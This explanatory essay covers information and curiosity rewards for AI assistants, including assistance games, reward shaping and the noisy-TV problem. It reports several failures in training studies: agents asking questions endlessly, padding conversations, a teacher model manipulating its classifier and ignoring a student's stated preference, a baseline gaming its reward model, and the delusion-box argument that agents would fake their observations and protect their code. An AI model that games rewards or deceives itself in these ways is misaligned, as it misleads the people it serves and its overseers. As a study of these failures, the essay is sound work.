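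Their experiments compare the helper with a second version of the program that was rewarded for reducing uncertainty about the user's meaning, with the same penalty for taking the user's time. Both versions answered ambiguous questions for a simulated user. With a small Llama model, the helper reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version rewarded for reducing uncertainty asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. The difference in scores is small, though even a program given the correct answer to rephrase scored only 0.62. The difference in the number of questions is clearer. With GPT-5.4-mini, answer quality was close between REVOIR and the methods based on uncertainty, with a slight edge for the version rewarded for reducing uncertainty, but those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

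When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as the drinks example suggests. It scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the version rewarded for reducing uncertainty scored 0.58 with 6.9. Here the extra questions did improve the answers slightly, so whether they were worth asking depends on how much the user minds being interrupted.

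In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even a baseline that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

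Ordinary reasoning models did not develop this behaviour on their own. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the models reason for longer, they asked for fewer clarifications, and their answers did not improve consistently. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to try to improve their answer to the question as they had understood it.

The users in these experiments were language models too, although human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. When the probability of tea is 0.95, one answer is worth nothing because it can't change the best guess. But if the person says "coffee" twice, and any slips are independent, coffee becomes the better guess. Two answers together are worth 0.031, which a program that looks only one question ahead doesn't calculate.

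### Watching someone build a house

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both players earn 1 point whenever either places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 for each mistake.

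The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting assistant built almost nothing, because most of its blocks were wrong early in training and it learned to stop placing them. It still did not help once it had better information, so its inaction was not sensible caution, though it might look that way from outside. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

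The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding how to act on it. A neural network uses the game so far to predict both the finished house and the person's next moves. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions before the assistant acts. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% without the assistant.

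To train an assistant for real people, the researchers needed a more realistic simulated human. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at about human speed. In a later study, participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. With the new assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant had learned to use corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

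This is good evidence that useful watching can emerge in a large assistance game without an information reward. It doesn't show whether asking questions can emerge too, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions, a second model playing the user and a third judging whether the user got what they wanted. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than a single reply.

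*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's preference may change every round and the two players start with no shared code. The human acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both see the reward. The paper gives both players efficient learning algorithms that eventually earn, on average, at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

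Two conditions of the guarantee matter for real assistants: the human must follow her half of the learning procedure, and the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, so that nothing the assistant does can influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

### When the means becomes an end

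A designer might still want to add a small reward for asking questions, since good assistants ask them and training could go faster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go with an example that has only three states. They leave the states abstract, but an assistant that works for clients fits them well:

- While it waits for a client, it earns 0. At each step it has a small chance $\epsilon$ of finding one.
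- While it asks a client about the job, it earns −1, because the questions take up the client's time. After each step it can either go on asking or deliver the work.
- When it delivers the work it earns a large reward $M$, and then it goes back to waiting.

Let $M$ be 20 and $\epsilon$ be 1/15. A good assistant waits 15 steps on average, then spends one step asking and one delivering. It earns 19 over those 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst possible assistant finds a client and asks questions forever, which loses 1 per step.

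If we now add a bonus of 2.5 for each step of asking, which is small beside the 20 for finished work, each of those steps earns a net 1.5. An assistant that does its job earns 21.5 over 17 steps, or 1.26 per step, while one that never stops asking earns 1.5 per step. So training with the bonus favours endless questions, the worst behaviour available by the client's standard. Any bonus above 2.25 has this effect. If clients are rarer, so that the assistant waits 100 steps for each one, a bonus of 1.2 is enough.

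Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the high-reward state is hard to revisit, and the agent can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful as a step towards the reward but poor in itself. Assistants will often meet the first condition, because their work usually ends once the goal is reached. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist earns the most reward by continuing to prompt short successes and never moving on to the longer ones that would cure her.

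Whether an information reward meets the second condition depends on what is rewarded. A reward for each question clearly meets it. A reward for each bit learned about a fixed preference usually doesn't, because there is a limited amount to learn. If someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, an assistant can learn only 1 bit about her preference, however many times it asks. It may ask a few questions too many, but the reward for asking shrinks until it does better by making the drink. In Jeon's model a preference can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is always something left to learn, but the information from one more question about the same option is roughly inversely proportional to the number already asked. Any fixed penalty per question would therefore eventually stop the assistant from asking.

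The supply of bits can also be practically endless. If preferences keep changing, old questions become informative again. If new people keep arriving, an agent can keep interviewing them without helping any of them. Some preferences take many bits to specify. Identifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely houses takes about 1,329 bits, so at half a bit per answer an assistant could ask more than 2,600 questions before it placed any blocks. In these cases an information bonus can recreate the trap, unless the designer sets its weight low enough or uses a form, such as potential-based shaping, that is meant to leave the best policy unchanged.

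A reward for asking can also enter training unintentionally. Companies often learn a reward function from people's choices between two pieces of behaviour, and those choices reflect what people expect to happen next as well as what has already happened. Someone who prefers a conversation with a clarifying question because she expects it to lead to a better answer may teach the system that the question is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues describe a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

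They prove that if people compare single steps and choose according to the future they expect, the standard method learns exactly this expected future value and treats it as the reward. In the client example, asking questions then looks almost as good as delivering the work, because delivery is only one step away. The assistant can get stuck even when the learned reward is mostly correct. With $M$ at 20 and $\epsilon$ at 1/15, a mixture of 87% true reward and 13% expected future value is enough to make it ask forever. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, fitting a model of human choice that learns reward and expected future value separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

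## Information rewards in the training of language models

A language model trained to hold conversations usually gets its reward only at the end. A bonus for information can credit it for a good question straight away, even if the conversation later fails. Wan and colleagues gave a model a bonus for working out what type of user it was talking to. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, gave one for getting replies that changed what the model did next. Both used the bonus alongside a task reward, though Kong and colleagues also tested it alone.

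### A teacher and a student with a hidden preference

The main experiment by Wan and colleagues is a school lesson. The model being trained plays a teacher who has to explain a topic, such as the respiratory system, to a student who learns best either from stories or from hands-on activities. The teacher doesn't know which. Three other language models take part:

- A simulated student answers the teacher and keeps the same learning style throughout the conversation.
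- A reward model scores the whole lesson at the end, without knowing the student's true style.
- A classifier reads the conversation after each exchange and gives a probability to each learning style.

Training updates the teacher but not the classifier, so the teacher cannot increase its reward by making the classifier more accurate. The teacher has to produce conversations from which the classifier can identify what the student likes.

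Wan and colleagues were concerned that training could reward a teacher for treating all students alike. If most students in the training data like hands-on activities, a teacher that gives everyone a hands-on lesson will score well on average. It will rarely try anything else, so it will not discover how much better it could do with the other students.

The bonus depends on the classifier's belief $b_t$ after turn $t$. Write $\theta^*$ for the student's true style. The table gives the three main versions of the bonus, with what the teacher earns when a student who likes stories gives an answer that moves the classifier away from even odds, in the right direction or the wrong one:

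| Bonus for the turn | Formula | Belief in stories goes from 0.5 to 0.9 | Belief in stories goes from 0.5 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | $b_t(\theta^*) - b_{t-1}(\theta^*)$ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Rise in log-accuracy | $\log_2 b_t(\theta^*) - \log_2 b_{t-1}(\theta^*)$ | 0.848 | −2.322 |
| Fall in entropy | $H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$ | 0.531 | 0.531 |

"Accuracy" here means the probability that the classifier gives to the student's true style. The first two versions therefore need an answer key that lists each student's true style, and the third does not. The rise in log-accuracy is information gain measured with that answer key. If students answer a question about their style correctly 90% of the time, and the classifier allows for the 10% error rate, the teacher can expect to gain 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, the same amount the cooking assistant expected from its first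 question.

Wan and colleagues also tried bonuses without the subtraction. These reward the teacher at every turn for the classifier's current accuracy or certainty, whether or not that turn changed either.

### Better personalised, not always better lessons

The researchers compared the trained teachers by giving pairs of lessons to Gemini, Google's language model. One lesson in each pair came from a teacher trained with a bonus, and the other came from a baseline teacher trained on the end-of-lesson reward alone. Gemini judged which lesson better suited the student's preference and, separately, which was the better conversation. A teacher no different from the baseline would win about half the time.

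| Bonus | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in log-accuracy | 74% | 57.5% |

Both bonuses taught the teacher to adapt, and to about the same degree. But Gemini rated the lessons worse than the baseline's when the teacher was rewarded for the rise in accuracy, and better when it was rewarded for the rise in log-accuracy. The accuracy bonus led by one point on personalisation, so a designer who measured only that would have picked the wrong bonus. The two formulas treat confident errors differently. Raising the classifier's probability for the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only 0.09 in accuracy but 3.32 bits in log-accuracy, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.01 subtracts 6.49 bits. It is unclear whether this explains the gap in quality.

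The judge was a language model reading text, and the students were also language models, so the percentages don't measure whether a child would learn more.

In a second experiment, the model played a health adviser who questions a user and then recommends an exercise strategy. It earned the task reward only if the strategy fitted the user's hidden profile. It succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the task reward alone, and up to 87.5% after training with a bonus. Wan and colleagues suspect that the model trained without a bonus memorised links between superficial details and particular strategies, which failed with new users, while the models trained with one learned to ask questions that distinguish users from each other.

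The adviser cannot do well without knowing its user, so the task reward and the bonus both favour asking. In the lesson, the bonus may favour asking when the task reward does not, because a reward model without information about the student's style can give a high score to a fluent, pleasant lesson that does not suit the student at all.

### Padding the conversation

Some of the bonuses made the conversations longer. These were the ones the teacher earned at every turn for the classifier's accuracy or certainty, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let the classifier start at 0.5, and let one question raise its probability for the true style to 0.9, where it stays. These are the bonuses for three possible lessons:

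| Lesson | Earning the accuracy at every turn | Earning the rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in turn 1, then teach for four turns | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| The same, then five turns of small talk | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Teach for four turns, then ask in turn 5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

Small talk doubles the first kind of bonus, although it gives the classifier no information. Subtracting 0.5, the score for guessing, from every turn's score reduces the totals for the first two lessons to 2 and 4, so padding still doubles the bonus. The teacher will pad as long as each extra turn adds more to the bonus than it takes from the end-of-lesson reward.

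Rewarding the rise in accuracy gives the teacher no incentive to keep talking. This reward is also the same whether the teacher asks about the student's style first or last, so any pressure to ask early has to come from the task reward, which should be higher if the teacher knows the style for the whole lesson. The first kind of bonus has the advantage of rewarding early questions, but it also gives the teacher an incentive to keep talking.

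The rise in accuracy is a case of potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a score $\Phi$ for each belief, called its potential, and the agent earns the change in that score at every step. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(b_t) - \Phi(b_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(b_T) - \Phi(b_0)$$

If the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.6 and up to 0.9 again, the teacher earns 0.4, loses 0.3 and earns 0.3, so the total is still 0.4. If an agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per turn, the bonus must be $\gamma\,\Phi(b_t) - \Phi(b_{t-1})$ for the terms to cancel in the same way.

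An assistant whose bonus is the rise in accuracy can collect at most 0.5 if it starts from even odds, however long it keeps asking questions. This rules out the endless questioning in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the bonus had no limit.

### A bonus that changes nothing in the end

Wan and colleagues rely on the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but for a conversation that ends, this is guaranteed only if the final potential is the same whatever the teacher does. In the sum above, $\Phi(b_0)$ doesn't depend on the teacher's actions, but $\Phi(b_T)$ does. A teacher that leaves the classifier at 0.9 earns 0.4, and one that leaves it at 0.5 earns nothing. The bonus therefore changes the objective by rewarding the teacher for ending the conversation with a more accurate classifier.

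To remove it, the designer has to set the potential to zero once the conversation is over. The last step then takes back whatever the teacher has built up:

| | Teacher that asks | Teacher that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus during the lesson | 0.4 | 0 |
| Final step, down to a potential of zero | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Because both teachers receive the same total bonus, only the task reward can make one better than the other. The bonus gives a teacher credit for a good question immediately instead of at the end of the lesson. This can make learning much faster, but it does not increase the total reward the teacher can get by asking questions.

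A designer has to choose whether the bonus can change the model's goal. A shaped bonus with a final potential of zero cannot distort the goal, but it also cannot correct a task reward that ignores what people want. A bonus with a nonzero final potential can make the model seek information the task reward does not call for, but it can also steer the model towards the wrong goal.

In the lesson experiment, the two teachers trained with shaped bonuses differed by 17 percentage points on quality. The theorem implies that their lessons should have been equally good, and that neither teacher should have beaten the baseline at what the end-of-lesson reward measures, if the shaping was neutral and training found the best policy. Either the final term mattered, or training stopped well short of the best policy and the bonus affected where it stopped. Language models rarely reach the best possible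 policy, so the second explanation would apply even if the theorem's guarantee held perfectly.

### Insisting on the wrong style

The entropy-based bonuses failed in a more disturbing way. They need no answer key, so they are the obvious choice for real conversations, where nobody can look up the user's true preferences. The teachers trained on them did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one lesson, the student said it preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior".

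Their explanation is that the teacher was influencing the classifier, which reads the whole conversation, including the teacher's own side. A lesson full of experiments and models of lungs looks like a lesson for a hands-on learner, especially if the student plays along. The teacher can therefore make the classifier confident by choosing the style itself, and it earns the same 0.531 bits whether the classifier is confidently right or confidently wrong. It can also use the same style of lesson with every student.

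This strategy fails for half the students when the classifier's guess is scored against each student's true learning style. A teacher that persuades the classifier that a student who prefers stories is a hands-on learner loses 0.4 under the accuracy bonus, or 2.3 bits under the log-accuracy bonus. Wan and colleagues found that the accuracy-based bonuses largely solved the problem.

The simulated students had a fixed style, so the teacher changed only the evidence, not what the students wanted. A system that learns about real people could change both, and entropy alone would not show which had changed.

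The baseline teacher, which had no bonus, also gamed its reward. It settled on a teaching style built around "role-playing video", which the reward model scored highly even though no student in the experiment had that learning style. The accuracy-based bonuses may have helped partly by steering the teacher away from this style.

They can do so only because the researchers wrote the students and knew their styles. For a real user, a company would have to get the true preference from another source, perhaps a questionnaire or the user's later choices. If the model can influence those too, they are no longer an independent check.

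### Credit for answers that change the next step

Kong and colleagues drop the classifier and the list of user types, so they don't need an answer key. Instead, they check whether a reply changed what the model did next.

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight next week." The model asks which airport to leave from, the user says Leeds, and the model searches for flights from Leeds. The training program then calculates how probable that search was in two situations: with the user's reply in view, and with the text "No information found." in its place. The model does not have to write anything new, because the program scores the search it has already made. The bonus for asking the question is

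$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\ln \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \ln \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the question, $o_t$ is the reply, $\varnothing$ is the text that replaces the reply, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. The next action consists of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), $y_1$ to $y_L$, and $y_{<k}$ denotes the tokens before the $k$th. If a typical token of the search has a probability of 0.8 with the reply and 0.5 without it, the bonus is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the reply doesn't change the probabilities, the bonus is 0.

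This reward falls between information gain and the value of information. As with the value of information, the model gets little reward for an answer that doesn't change its plan. But the formula doesn't measure whether the new plan is better, so an answer that moves the model from a good action to a bad one can get as much reward as one that improves its plan.

The bonus also counts only an answer's effect on the model's next action. If a user mentions a nut allergy in answer to a question and the model then asks about the budget, the allergy has hardly affected that next action. The first question therefore receives almost no bonus, even if knowing about the allergy later prevents a dangerous order.

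Kong and colleagues prove that the average of their measure equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. The proof compares what the model does after a particular reply with its average behaviour over all the replies it might have received. In training, however, the comparison is with its behaviour after the placeholder "No information found." If a user answers "OK" to everything, the replies contain no information, yet a model that moves on after "OK" and would have repeated its question after the placeholder still earns a bonus. The wording of the placeholder seems to matter little, since three alternatives, one of them a string of random tokens, changed the average bonus by less than 7%. But they all stand for a missing reply, so this test does not address the difference between a missing reply and an uninformative one.

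The second result is a minimum. Suppose the user has one of $M$ equally likely goals, and the model must identify it with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The replies must then supply at least this much information, here in bits:

$$\log_2 M - h(\delta) - \delta \log_2 (M-1)$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of a two-way belief split into $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. For eight goals and 90% success, it comes to 3 − 0.469 − 0.281 = 2.25 bits. No model can succeed that often with less. The result does not promise that a model with 2.25 bits, or with twenty, will do anything useful with them.

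### Fading the bonus out

The underlying training method compares groups of five conversations that start from the same request and reinforces what the model did in the more successful ones. When all five fail, there is no difference in success to learn from. For the larger of the two models that Kong and colleagues trained, this happened early in training in 38% of groups in one set of tasks and 76% in another. The information bonus still varies from turn to turn in these groups, so the model can learn from a conversation in which it asked the right question but then got the booking wrong.

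A gate sets how much the bonus counts. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five task scores, the model learns from

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \beta\, g\, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma/\tau}}$$

$A_{\text{task}}$ compares a conversation's score with the average of its group, and $A_{\text{info}}$ does the same for each turn's information bonus. The designer chooses the weight $\beta$ and the sensitivity $\tau$. When all five conversations score the same, $\sigma$ is 0 and $g$ is at its maximum of 0.5. $g$ shrinks as the scores differ more.

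How far the bonus fades depends heavily on $\tau$. In one set of tasks, $\beta$ and $\tau$ were both 0.5, so the bonus had a weight of at most 0.25. If two of the five conversations score 1 and the other three score 0, the weight drops to about 0.14. Scores of 0 and 1 cannot vary much more than this, so the gate roughly halves the bonus at most and never removes it. In the customer-service tasks, $\tau$ was 0.05, and a single success among the five conversations makes the bonus negligible.

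The gate depends on how much the scores differ, not on whether the conversations succeed. When all five succeed, $\sigma$ is also 0 and the bonus again has its full weight. The model then learns to prefer the more informative turns, even though every conversation succeeded.

Comparing each turn with the group average partly protects against padding. A turn of small talk earns a bonus near zero, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. On two sets of tasks, Kong and colleagues saw the number of turns rise early in training and then level off or fall. The bonus also became increasingly concentrated in the first few turns. On the customer-service tasks, where the untrained model was already long-winded, conversations got shorter from the start.

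### What the bonus added

Kong and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Their tasks included planning trips, guessing a hidden object, writing code from incomplete instructions and dealing with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. GPT-4o-mini played the user. These are the averages over 13 scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
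| Information reward alone | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Task reward and bonus, no gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Best competing method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Task reward and gated bonus | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The second row shows a rare test in which information was a language model's only training objective. The training slightly improved task completion in one model and made it slightly worse in the other, compared with no training.

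Adding the information reward as a bonus was worthwhile only with the gate. At a fixed weight, Qwen2.5-7B performed just below RAGEN and Qwen3-4B just above UserRL, two training methods with no information reward. With the gate, the models beat the same two methods by about 11% and 16%. Performance held up when the weight $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell sharply at 2.

The averages are rough because they mix success rates with accumulated points, and one task, clarifying vague requests, contributes nearly a third of the total for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving that task out doesn't change the order of the model's column. One of the scores behind the 0.312 must also be wrong, because the model is reported as passing every test on 34.2% of the programming tasks but only 28.5% of the tests overall. Correcting the error would probably move the average by 0.01 or 0.02.

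The gains were smallest on the hardest tasks. As a customer-service agent for the phone company, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 18.1% of the time with the gated bonus and 17.5% with RAGEN.

The same bonus helped an even smaller model learn Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and learn to shop on a simulated website. Neither task involves asking anyone what they want, but the bonus still applies because its formula rewards any feedback that affects the next action, whether or not it comes from a person.

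### Vague questions

A model could game this bonus by asking something broad, such as "Could you tell me more?" A long, rambling reply might change the model's next action considerably without supplying the order number it needs. To check for this, Kong and colleagues sorted questions into targeted ones, which ask for specific information relevant to the task, and generic ones.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
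|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by bonus | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average bonus for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average bonus for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

With the gate, the model earned the most for asking targeted questions. Response length was largely unrelated to the size of the bonus, and targeted questions still earned the most when the researchers compared turns of similar length. Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations became about 30% longer.

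Both columns used the same formula for the bonus, but the formula measures the model's own probabilities, and the models differed. Wan and colleagues froze their classifier, so the measure stayed fixed for their teacher. Here the bonus is measured with the same model that is being trained. As the model learns, its probabilities can become more sensitive to chatty replies, so its generic questions receive a larger bonus than before. The figures fit this explanation, but they could also arise if the ungated model simply got longer replies.

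Another check found that turns of reasonable quality earned an average bonus of 0.380 on the customer-service tasks, while meaningless ones, such as repeated messages and invalid commands, earned 0.017. This suggests that the bonus gives little reward to nonsense. But the check counted as good any message that was neither empty nor a repeat, so it cannot show whether the bonus favours useful questions over pointless ones that the model had not asked before.

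Both checks test for failures that the researchers anticipated. They would have missed a teacher that kept insisting on hands-on lessons, because its questions could still have been specific.

### Who is answering

The models in both experiments learned from simulated users, and the usefulness of an information bonus depends on the quality of the users' replies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. They warn that the model can game the reward if the simulated user reveals everything at the first vague question. Their simulated user reveals details only when the question is specific.

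Kong and colleagues tested their trained Qwen2.5-7B on two other versions of the user: GPT-4o-mini with improved instructions, and the stronger GPT-4.1. Average scores on UserGym (the set of eight tasks that includes trip planning), the programming tasks and the customer-service tasks were as follows:

| Simulated user | UserGym | Programming | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as in training | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
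| GPT-4o-mini, improved instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

The model did at least as well with each of the two replacement simulated users, so it had not merely adapted to the quirks of the original one. But both replacements were meant to play the user better, and some of the improved instructions told the user to give complete answers and show appreciation for a good question. A user who is impatient or contradicts herself would be a harder test. The comparison also includes only the model with the gated bonus, so it does not show whether that model would still outperform the other models with a different user.

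In one of the eight UserGym tasks, the model has to persuade the user of a given opinion. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.289 before training and 0.535 after training with the gated bonus, slightly below the 0.548 it reached with RAGEN. Qwen3-4B scored higher with the gated bonus (0.556) than with RAGEN (0.511). Persuasion clearly did not depend on the bonus, but the bonus did nothing to discourage it. When a user explains why she disagrees, her reply changes the model's next argument, and the model earns the bonus just as it would for learning which city she wants to fly from.

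## Earning the reward without learning anything

Kong and colleagues found that meaningless turns earned their model almost no bonus. With other formulas, an agent can earn a large bonus from signals that give it no information. Which signals earn a bonus depends on the quantity the designer chose to measure.

### Noise that never runs out

Prediction error is one of the easiest quantities to compute. The agent predicts what it will observe next and gets more reward the worse its prediction is. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. With one version of the reward, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, even though their training didn't use the score. Burda and colleagues think this is partly because game designers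 lead players from one new thing to the next, so reaching something new tends to earn points.

They then added the same reward as a bonus on top of a task reward. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. With the task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Next they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

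The agent keeps earning reward from the television because it can't learn to predict what the screen will show. If the next observation is random, even an agent with a perfect model earns an expected reward at each step equal to the observation's entropy. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a hidden part of the environment can have the same effect, even if the world isn't truly random. People are hard to predict for all three reasons, so an assistant with this reward could earn it from almost any conversation.

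Suppose the assistant says, "Pick a number between 1 and 1,000." If the user picks at random, her answer carries almost 10 bits of surprise but reveals nothing about what she wants. The assistant can ask again as soon as she has answered.

Information gain excludes this kind of surprise because it subtracts the entropy an answer would have even if the user's taste were known. Suppose the cooking assistant asks "mild or spicy?" 100 times, and the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently each time. Each answer contains 0.469 bits of noise, however well the assistant knows her. Over 100 questions, the assistant can expect about 48 bits of surprise but only 1 bit of information, because there was only 1 bit to learn. Almost all of that bit comes from the first few answers.

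### Repairs for the noisy television

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first fix for this problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. An agent cannot get better at predicting static, so it should earn no reward from static.

Deepak Pathak and co-workers later tried to remove noise from the agent's inputs. Their method learns which features of a scene help to identify the action the agent has just taken, and it measures prediction error only on those features. It should therefore ignore leaves blowing in the wind, because the agent's actions don't affect them. But it did not filter out the television in the maze, because the picture changed only when the agent pressed the button and so depended on the agent's actions.

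The choice of reward formula can decide whether an agent learns anything. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several rewards in a grid of 900 squares. Half were predictable, and the other half showed a new random 200-bit pattern at every visit. Two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber published in 1991 left the agent with average errors of 7.11 and 2.94 on the predictable half. The best possible error on the random half is about 7.07, so with the worse reward the agent predicted the learnable squares about as poorly as an ideal predictor would predict the random ones.

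*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television reward hacking and suggests using the prediction error as the potential in potential-based shaping. Suppose the error is 5 in front of the television and 1 everywhere else, and the agent discounts later rewards by 0.99 per step:

| Step | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Turn to the television | 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95 |
| Keep watching | 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 |
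| Turn away | 0.99 × 1 − 5 = −4.01 |

The agent gets one large bonus for finding the television, loses a little reward for every further step in front of it, and loses the bonus when it leaves.

Some fixes stop an agent from getting stuck watching one kind of television but leave it vulnerable to another. *BAMDP Shaping* considers a bonus that would not reward watching a screen flip at random between a few preset images, but could keep the agent watching forever if the screen always had new images to show. Rewarding information gain can fail in the same way if the designer defines too broadly what the agent should learn. An agent rewarded for learning what every image looks like will always have another image to study. The reward runs out only if there is a limited amount to learn, as there is about one person's taste in food.

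### An agent that writes its own observations

An agent might also manufacture its observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this possibility in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also a program for the box, which can replace whatever the world sends with anything the agent likes. They compared four idealised agents, none of which a real computer could run exactly:

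- The reinforcement-learning agent reads its reward from its observations.
- The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached its goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent earns reward each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can.

Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can program it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if a box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

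$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box works. The goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent programs it to show something predictable, and so stops observing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from using a delusion box to invent its own observations, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. Suppose it begins with 1,024 equally likely worlds, of which 16 contain a delusion box. Finding the box rules out the other 1,008, which gives the agent 6 bits of information. It can't learn which of the 16 it lives in by watching invented observations, so it has to observe the real world to gain the remaining 4 bits.

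This led Ring and Orseau to suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. They also considered agents whose code the environment can change. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets all the reward it can, so it only has to protect its code, and it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to protect itself, but it still has a reason to study the world, though not to treat the people in it well.

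Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments". They claim only that the best possible knowledge-seeking agent, one that already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently. For an agent that is still learning, they only expect similar behaviour.

Hibbard also objects that knowledge-seeking agents have a very specialised goal, while designers need a way to stop agents with other goals from deceiving themselves. He proposes calculating how well an agent is doing from its learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and when he can't see them, he judges this from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs would not change that belief, because he knows it is a film.

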